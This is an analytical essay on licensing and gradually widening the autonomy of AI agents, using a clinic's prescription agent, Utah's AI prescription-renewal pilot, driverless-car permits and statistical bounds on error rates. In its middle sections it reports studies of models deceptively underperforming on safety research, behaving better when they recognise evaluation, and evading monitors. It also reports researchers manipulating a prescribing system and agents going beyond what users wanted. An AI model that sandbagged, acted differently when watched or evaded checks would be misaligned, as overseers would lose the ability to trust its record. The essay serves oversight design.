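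FDA cites this work as inspiration, but it would still authorise a device rather than license a practitioner. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, goes further and would create three classes of licence, each with a level of autonomy from L0 to L3, and a board to govern them. Any rule that restricts AI's scope of practice or limits market entry would need a two-thirds majority of the board, so just over a third of its members could block a new restriction.

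The main objection to all these schemes is that an exam reveals more about a doctor than about a model. An examiner who asks for the maximum dose of a drug does not also check that the candidate would notice the wrong patient's name on the screen. The examiner can assume many abilities that the exam doesn't cover, because doctors have similar training and ordinary human perception and memory. A model may know the maximum dose but lack an ability that no examiner would think to test in a person.

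*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers replaced the correct choice in 68 medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". The accuracy of six models fell by between about 9 and 38 percentage points, which suggests that some of them had relied on familiar patterns in the answers. Accuracy fell least in models designed to reason at length before answering, so the problem may be smaller in current models. Doctors might also have done worse on the altered questions, but the researchers did not test any.

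Supporters of licensing can reply that an exam is only the first step. A supervised period tests the agent on real work, including abilities nobody thought to put in the exam, and FDA's benchmarks already cover some things a medical exam takes for granted. This is a good answer for work the agent did under supervision, but a much weaker one for other work in the same scope of practice. A licensed doctor can usually be trusted with an unfamiliar variation on a familiar case, but there is less reason to extend that trust to a model. The Chamber makes a similar point when it objects to the word "competency" and asks FDA to evaluate specific tasks instead.

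Bressman and colleagues would license the base model, whereas FDA would evaluate the finished device. FDA's choice seems better for agents, because two clinics could use the same licensed model and one of them could connect it to a prescribing system that lets it prescribe more than the maximum dose.

The legal position is unsettled too. In the United States, FDA regulates medical products and the states license the people who practise medicine, but an agent that prescribes may fall under both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe drugs with state approval. A commentary from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the law is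 at best unclear until such a bill passes. It notes that the bill has not left committee, and that Utah has gone ahead with its prescribing experiment anyway.

According to Lenz, the premarket tests in FDA's paper appear to fit within existing processes, while the ideas for monitoring after release may need new powers. So FDA could probably ask the maker of a prescribing device for these tests. But passing them would not determine whether the device is allowed to do work that state law reserves for licensed professionals.

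### Whether conduct under review predicts conduct without it

The clinic's 400 requests resemble the supervised period in a licensing scheme, because the agent did real work while a pharmacist checked every order. But the clinic wants to know what will happen when the pharmacist stops checking, and the record of those requests may be misleading about that.

One reason is that reviewers tend to trust the outputs they are supposed to check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A pharmacist who approves an agent's draft may likewise be agreeing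 with it without working out the answer independently.

The clinic can estimate how much this matters by planting mistakes, as the retailer could with refunds. Suppose the pharmacist corrected six minor mistakes in the 400 drafts and, in a separate test, caught 15 of 20 planted mistakes, or 75%. If real mistakes are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the agent made about eight, and about two reached patients. The clinic must stop any planted mistake the pharmacist misses from becoming a real order.

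Once review ends, all eight mistakes would reach patients, four times as many as before, even though the agent is no worse. With a pharmacist who caught 95% of mistakes, the increase would be twentyfold. A careful reviewer makes the record more reliable, but also prevents more of the harm that will occur once review stops. The clinic should therefore base its decision on the agent's error rate before corrections, not on how many patients were harmed during the supervised period.

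The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models may well be better.

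Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that recognising a test affects how models behave. They measured how often OpenAI models took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, and found that the models did this less when they were aware of being evaluated. The situations were artificial and designed to provoke misconduct, so the results do not show how often models act covertly in ordinary work. They do suggest that a clean record on obvious tests deserves less weight than the same record on real cases.

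In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research into AI capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful outputs, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

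The result shows that an agent can hold back without telling anyone, and that a low score may not reflect what it can do. Someone who saw only the safety tasks might have taken 10% for the model's limit. The result is not evidence that Astra works worse when nobody is checking, because OpenAI varied the stated purpose of the work and not the supervision. The clinic could make a similar comparison by giving its agent pairs of equally difficult requests about different drugs, such as a blood pressure tablet and an opioid. If the agent missed more problems in one set, the clinic would know not to rely on an average across all drugs.

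A common-sense way to deal with test recognition is to check live work without warning. After the agent has acted, the clinic could pick orders at random for a pharmacist to examine. If nothing in the agent's instructions or data reveals which orders the clinic will pick, the agent cannot take special care over them, so the checked orders represent the unchecked ones. The clinic can start these checks while the pharmacist still approves every order, by making the system return the same message to the agent whether or not an order is waiting for approval.

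This largely removes the difference between checked and unchecked orders, but the agent may still work carefully because it has information that the clinic audits some of its orders. The results would then be weak evidence of how it would work if the audits ended. Unannounced checks also don't help if the checker can't recognise the problem, as OpenAI's monitors mostly couldn't. If the clinic checks one order in ten, even a perfect checker will find only about a tenth of the agent's mistakes, and the check will come too late for some of those patients, who will already have taken the tablets.

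## Widening an agent's authority in steps

An organisation can remove human review in stages, each with a fixed degree of autonomy and a stated condition for moving to the next. Utah is trying this with an AI system that renews prescriptions, which is close to what the clinic's agent does. The state has published the contract and some of the results.

The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited trial, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite the title, the company and the state signed it in October 2025. The pilot began in January 2026 and runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

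### Utah's three phases

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and whether the drug is working. Finally, it either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it can renew only drugs on a list of about 190.

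The agreement divides the rollout into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the order goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the order has gone out | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
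| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

Physicians read as many cases in phase two as in phase one, so phase two shortens patients' waits without reducing doctors' work. It is also the first phase in which the system's mistakes reach people, though a doctor is still likely to notice them soon. Doctors' workload falls in phase three, when most mistakes would go unseen.

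Under the written agreement, phase one covers 250 patients in total, and phase two covers every decision for the next 1,000. Some press accounts differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA Health Forum* article, also gives 250 patients for phase one, but Medical Economics (2026) and Deseret News (2026) reported 250 renewals in each drug class. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check on 10% of cases, which resembles the sampling in phase three.

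Doctronic may still be following the per-class version in practice. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, the same number that Deseret News gives, and the AI office can add safeguards or approve amendments in writing. The per-class version would be much stricter, because it requires at least 2,250 renewals. It would also mean that a long run of renewals for blood pressure tablets could not qualify the system to renew antidepressants alone.

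A larger gap is that the agreement names benchmarks but sets no pass marks. It requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the system, for example, but not to reach any particular rate. The 250 patients are therefore a minimum amount of experience, not a test the system can fail. One benchmark, the share of eligible requests the system approves, doesn't measure safety, since a system that approved everything would score 100%.

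The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since asked for more in *Regulatory Relief Process*, its general guide for healthcare companies. The guide calls for public quarterly reports that give the date of each move between phases and the benchmark results that triggered it. It also asks companies to compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. But a company that discloses the triggering result only after the move could still choose its pass mark after seeing the data.

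### What the first results show

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged this appropriate in 69% of them and overly cautious in the rest.

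Out of every 1,000 cases, the system would recommend renewal in about 720, and physicians would question 65 of those. It would escalate the other 280, of which 87 would not have needed escalation. Across both kinds of decision, the first physician agreed with the system about 85% of the time.

The most often quoted figure is higher, at 97%. This is the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician thought appropriate, after a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited this figure in calling the results "very reasonable".

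A second review that covers only disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The second physician reviewed the 65 renewals that the first had questioned, and apparently sided with the system on about 43, but did not review the 655 that the first had approved. If a second physician had objected to just 5% of those, both physicians would have agreed with the system on only about 86% of its recommendations. The 97% figure is accurate, but it uses a generous standard, since it counts every recommendation that at least one of the two physicians supported.

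Some disagreement is normal, because two doctors often judge the same case differently. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, but gives no figures. Establishing this would require two physicians to judge the same cases independently, including the easy ones. The second looks cannot provide that comparison because they cover only cases that one doctor had already found doubtful.

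The physicians also judged most cases on the information the system had gathered. If the system had no record of a patient's failing kidneys, the physician might not have known about them either, and the two would agree. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues on the system's apparent lack of access to laboratory results and physicians' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

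Utah's Department of Commerce had earlier reported a much better result, with the system matching doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). This figure probably comes from a study, described in Doctronic's proposal, that compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits and found matching treatment plans in 99.2%. Planning treatment in urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

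In October 2026 the Utah public radio station KUER published figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. According to Nonalgorithmic, they show that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That seems inconsistent with the system recommending renewal in 72% of cases, but the two figures probably have different denominators. The 2,317 may include requests from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list, while the 72% may count only cases that reached a decision. The state could explain the difference by publishing how many requests ended at each step.

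The same figures include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both physicians disagreed with the system. If all 13 were completed, they make up more than 2% of completed renewals, close to the 3% that neither physician supported in the first five months. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but in phase one a physician could stop any bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

### Who decides that a phase is over

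Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose, the side effects and the patient's other medicines are still acceptable. Patients who keep renewing without this check may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

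The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

This was a reasonable answer about the patients in phase one, whose orders a doctor still approved, but it did much less to address the board's worry about later phases. Officials wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase two but did not define the term. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme, and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

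The AI office also has two roles that can conflict. It helps companies find a way around rules that block their products, and it judges whether those products are safe enough to continue. The American College of Physicians urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was "independently validated evidence" that they were safe and effective. Up to that point, the published results had come from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an outside review by ten volunteer clinicians and formed a joint working group with the board.

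Outside security researchers had raised a different problem a few weeks before the board's letter. Axios reports that they manipulated the system behind the pilot into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories and tripling a patient's dose of a pain medicine, and that flaws remained after they told the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

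The state's point about typical users is weaker for the later phases. Someone who wants a drug that a doctor would refuse has little reason to fool the system while a physician reads every order, but much more once that review stops. Phase one can't show how often people will try this later, so the state would need a separate test of deliberate manipulation before phase three.

In a May 2026 memo proposing new conditions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring access to each patient's health record but recommended a softer rule. Doctronic would ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and would write down the reason if they declined. The office argued this partly on the grounds that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list was not as safe a substitute for health records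 as the recommendation assumed. It includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests to be used safely, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic for which the office proposed blood tests in the same memo.

The memo was more careful about individual drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the system would ask about bleeding before each renewal, limit the first renewal to 30 days, and require a physician's visit at about 90 days. This gives the system less authority over riskier drugs, which is easier to defend than moving all 190 drugs to a new phase on the same day.

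The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. At that rate, the 2,250 required under the per-class version of the rule would take almost three years, even if they were spread evenly across the nine classes. A co-founder has also said that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, and it is unclear whether cases completed before such a change would still count.

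Utah has meanwhile added other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists acne care and postpartum physical therapy among the new uses. According to *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026), an AI system may now issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. Issuing a first prescription is harder than renewing one, and Utah has sensibly kept full review so that the AI doesn't get a harder task and more autonomy at the same time.

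### California's permits for driverless cars

California has used stages for driverless cars for much longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit:

- Testing with a driver. A trained employee sits behind the wheel and can take over at any moment.
- Driverless testing. The driver's seat may be empty, but the company must keep a communication link with the car and give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with it.
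- Deployment. The company may offer the vehicle to the public. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

Each permit applies only to a stated range of roads, speeds and weather, so a company that wants to add freeways or fog has to apply again. This range corresponds to the setting in an agent's specification.

Rules that the DMV adopted in 2026 require at least 50,000 miles of driving in each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Much like Utah's 250 patients, these minimums guarantee some experience, but a company could meet them without learning much about rare events. US drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so 50,000 miles without a death is almost no evidence about a car's risk of fatal crashes. The DMV therefore also has to judge the company's safety case, and it can refuse a permit even if the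 company has driven the required miles.

For years, California required companies that tested with a driver to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode and every time the driver or the system ended that mode. The reports gave the public both the number of these events and the amount of driving, which Utah's percentages do not. But they were a poor way to compare companies. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would report more events than one that let its cars continue, even if the first company's cars were safer. Similarly, an AI agent that escalates many cases may be weak or cautious, and someone has to read the cases to find out which.

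The permits also let the state move a company back a step by withdrawing part of its authority, without ending the whole programme. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but Cruise could still test with a driver. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets.

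### Software agents with no regulator

Most AI agents outside medicine and transport gain autonomy without a regulator's permission. A coding agent, for example, may at first ask before it edits a file or runs a command. The user can approve each request, permanently allow one type of command, or turn off the prompts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use these settings. The study covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in more than 40%.

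Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This looks like Utah's change from review before release to review afterwards, except that each user decides when to make the change, usually based on an impression, and no one has to review every action afterwards.

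The agent also worked alone for longer. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures are probably higher now.

Among agents that customers had built, about 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, so they are rough. When agents take millions of actions, even a small share can be a large number.

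Companies sometimes replace the user's approval with a different check. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which another AI model decides whether an action is safe enough to run. Anthropic explained that users were already approving 93% of prompts, though the approval log alone doesn't show whether those actions were fine or people had stopped reading. In Anthropic's tests, the checking model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A careful person would do better, but the model may still catch more than a user who approves everything, and the main alternative to auto mode is switching the prompts off.

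Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, require human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, and regularly check whether the human oversight works. It also recommends a gradual rollout, in which a company might begin with trained users, a few tools and low-risk internal systems, and add to each later.

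This advice is more flexible than Utah's phases, because a company can widen one kind of access while holding the others fixed. If a problem then appears, the new access is probably the cause. But the framework lets each organisation decide what result justifies the next step and who checks it. A manager who has promised savings from an agent can follow the advice and still widen the agent's permissions on weak evidence.

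### Writing a stage that can fail

The clinic could improve on this with a short written plan. Suppose it wants to switch from approving its agent's work before release to reviewing it the same day, for blood pressure tablets only.

The clinic should write down the entry condition before it looks at the results. In Utah, the agreement rate over the same five months was 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on which decisions were counted and how many doctors reviewed them. With a pass mark of 95%, the agent would fail on two of these measures and pass on the third. If the clinic chooses the measure afterwards, it will be tempted to choose the one the agent passes. The condition should also name any mistake that stops the move regardless of the average, such as renewing a drug for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. If too few suitable cases arrive in the planned period, the agent keeps its current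 level of authority.

The person who judges the result should not have a stake in the verdict. This is hard to arrange in a small clinic, since the pharmacist would like to spend less time checking and the manager has paid for the agent. A pharmacist from another clinic could mark a random sample of cases, including ones that the first pharmacist approved, without seeing the first verdict. That would avoid the one-sided second review in Utah. The outside pharmacist also needs the power to block an increase in the agent's authority, and the manager should not be able to simply overrule that decision.

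The clinic should log every request, including those the agent never finished. For each drug, the log would show the number of requests received, patients who gave up, cases the agent escalated, orders it drafted, and drafted orders the pharmacist changed. The clinic would then notice if the error rate looked good only because the agent had started passing difficult patients to staff, or if escalations fell after the supplier adjusted the agent to approve more.

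Finally, the plan needs to let the clinic return to approval before release at short notice. It should state what triggers the return, who can order it, and whether it applies to one drug or all of them. The clinic must also keep enough pharmacist hours available. If it gives those hours to other work as soon as the agent gains more authority, a return to full checking would leave patients waiting for their tablets, and staff would be reluctant to order it. The return also doesn't correct orders that have already gone out, so the clinic needs a list of every order the agent has issued since the last satisfactory check. Someone can then call the patients who may have the wrong medicine at home.

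## How many error-free cases are enough

The clinic's written plan must still state how many requests the agent has to handle without a harmful error before the pharmacist stops approving its orders in advance. That number depends on the harmful error rate the clinic wants to rule out, meaning the share of cases in which the agent does something that could cause harm of a stated severity. Renewing a drug despite a recorded allergy would count, but misspelling a street name probably wouldn't.

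### The rule of three

A clean record never proves that an agent's rate of harmful errors is zero. An agent that makes a harmful error in one of every 500 cases, on average, will get through 100 cases without one about 82% of the time. But a long clean record makes high error rates implausible, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on the plausible rate.

Suppose the agent's true rate is p and its errors are independent of each other. It handles one case without harm with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

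(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful errors per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 750 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

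The clinic's 400 requests are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 750 harmful errors per 100,000. If only 60 of those requests fit the task the clinic wants to hand over, the upper bound rises to 5,000 per 100,000. For the 250 patients in Utah's first phase, it would be 1,200 per 100,000 even if every renewal had been faultless.

The agent's true error rate may be far below the bound, which is not an estimate of that rate. 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

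A single harmful error raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. After one error in 1,000 cases, the clinic could rule out only rates above 0.47%. To get back to 0.3%, it would need about 1,580 cases in total with no second error.

### Why the real bound is usually higher

The calculation requires independent cases, but cases are often related. If the agent misreads one patient's record, it may repeat the mistake at every renewal. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent cases.

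Suppose 1,000 renewals come from 200 patients with five each, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the renewals count as about 333 independent cases and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.9%. Large groups can raise the bound even more, even when the cases within them resemble each other only weakly. If the same 1,000 renewals cover ten drugs with 100 each, and r is only 0.05, the design effect is almost 6 and the bound is about 1.8%.

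The clinic cannot work out r from a clean record, because every outcome is the same. It could check whether minor mistakes cluster by patient or drug, and assume that serious ones would cluster the same way. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in AI agents that do office-style work, accounts for related cases when it estimates uncertainty. It resamples its 76 source tasks 5,000 times, keeping all the cases from each task together. This method needs some failures in the data. Otherwise every resample would also have none, and the estimated uncertainty would wrongly be zero.

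Clinics also tend to start with easy cases, which is safer but provides little evidence about hard ones. If 1,000 error-free cases include only 50 patients with complicated histories, the upper bound on the error rate for those patients is about 6%, not the 0.3% for all cases. Even a modest change in the share of hard cases matters. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a study of driverless cars, gives an example in which difficult situations make up 14% of driving in one setting and 9% in another. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1 of 100 hard cases and 1 of 10,000 easy ones. Increasing the share of hard cases from 9% to 14% would raise its overall error rate by half.

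Reviewers also miss some errors. If the pharmacist notices 75% of harmful errors, as in the test with planted mistakes, 1,000 apparently clean cases provide only as much evidence as 750 cases with perfect review, and the bound rises to 0.4%. Because that test used only 20 planted mistakes, the pharmacist's true detection rate could be as low as half, which would raise the bound to 0.6%.

Records can also be too coarse. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that logs that count failures without recording their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The clinic's equivalent would be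 a log that records "error" for both a dangerous renewal and a needless referral to the pharmacist.

### Stopping when the record looks good

Suppose the clinic requires 250 clean cases in a row and restarts the count after every harmful error. Any agent that is ever right will eventually pass. An agent with a true harmful-error rate of 1.2% has about a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt, in line with the rule of three. If the clinic keeps restarting the count, that agent will pass after about 1,600 cases on average, having made about 19 harmful errors. Restarting is fair if the supplier has really changed the agent, because the new count then applies to a new version.

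Fixing the number of cases in advance solves the problem, but the clinic may want to stop early if the agent is plainly bad, or continue after one unlucky error. Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows both. The tester can look at the results after every case because the stopping rule already accounts for the repeated checks.

Before starting, the clinic sets an acceptable rate of harmful errors, say 1 in 1,000, and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 100. After each case, it calculates how many times more likely the record so far would be at the acceptable rate than at the unacceptable one. Each clean case multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each harmful error divides it by ten. The agent passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

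An agent that makes no harmful errors passes after 332 cases. Each harmful error adds about 254 cases to that requirement, and if two occur within roughly the first 180 cases, the agent fails. An agent at the unacceptable error rate has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the clinic checks the results. A fixed-size test against the same rate needs 299 error-free cases, so being able to check results at any point requires 33 more. Sequential testing doesn't correct for related cases or missed errors, and an agent whose error rate lies between the two named values could pass or fail.

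### What a sample can miss

Once the pharmacist stops reading every order, the clinic has to rely on a sample. Suppose the agent makes one harmful error per 1,000 cases, or about ten in 10,000 cases. If the clinic reviews a random 10% of those 10,000 cases, it will find one error on average, but it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of finding none. That chance rises to about 61% with a 5% sample, or to about 47% with a 10% sample if the pharmacist notices only three in four errors.

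By the rule of three, the clinic would need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. It could find more errors by choosing which cases to review. If a tenth of the orders involve risky drugs and account for half of the harmful errors, reviewing all of those would find about five errors, compared with about one in the same number of random orders. But a sample chosen for risk overstates the agent's average error rate unless the clinic corrects for how it chose the cases, so it makes sense to review some random orders too.

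### Failures too rare to test for

The number of error-free cases needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes about three million error-free cases. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a much harder target, the often-quoted requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

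"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for some period. According to the paper, the observer should expect only an even chance that the program will run for the same period again before it fails. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. By the same formula, a clinic that has seen 1,000 error-free orders and has no other information has an even chance of another 1,000, and a 95% chance of only about 53 more.

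Repairing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

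They concluded that testing alone cannot show that a failure rate is very low, and that anyone who claims such a rate must have strong reasons besides the test results. They considered the developer's track record, mathematical proofs and backup systems, and judged that even together these were not enough for the most demanding requirements.

People have since credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny this and say the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the simulation and its automatic judge can be trusted. The same applies to AI agents. A company could run a million simulated prescription requests, but the result would be only as good as the simulated patients and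 the judge.

### What Waymo's miles can settle

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it arrived at 275 million miles, which is the rule of three with p set to that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

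Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so the test requires many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a 20% lower death rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Showing the same improvement for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles.

Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five US metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, about 180 instead of more than 1,000. They were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three instead of 58. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

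The analysis does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to test this, and a simple calculation supports this. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles. The drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but it is indirect evidence.

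The result may not apply to other driving conditions or to Waymo's current software. Waymo left out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and its cities get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also noted that the cars use only roads mapped beforehand. Waymo pooled every software release, so the result describes the service over several years.

The comparison also depends on how many human crashes go unrecorded. Waymo adjusted the human injury rate upward because federal researchers estimate that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

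An independent study gives partial support. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 through 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. A good average can therefore conceal a place where the system does badly. Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two studies may both be right, since they cover different years and kinds of crash.

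### Adding what was known before the test

A clinic usually knows something about the risk of errors before the agent's first live case. The agent may have passed demanding tests, or the prescribing system may block any dose above a set maximum. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the results of live cases. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible error rate, and updates those probabilities as results arrive. But few people could justify a complete prior, and if no failures have been observed, the result can depend mostly on a guess made for convenience.

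Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target." The method then calculates the least favourable result across all priors that fit this belief. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability sits just above the rate the assessor wants to rule out, where an error-free record reduces it least.

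For a record with no failures, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the target, θ is the prior confidence that the system meets it, and n is the number of clean cases. Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question, with a target 100 times safer than human drivers. Someone who was 90% confident in that target beforehand would need 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the cars matched human drivers. Someone who was only 10% confident would need 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million.

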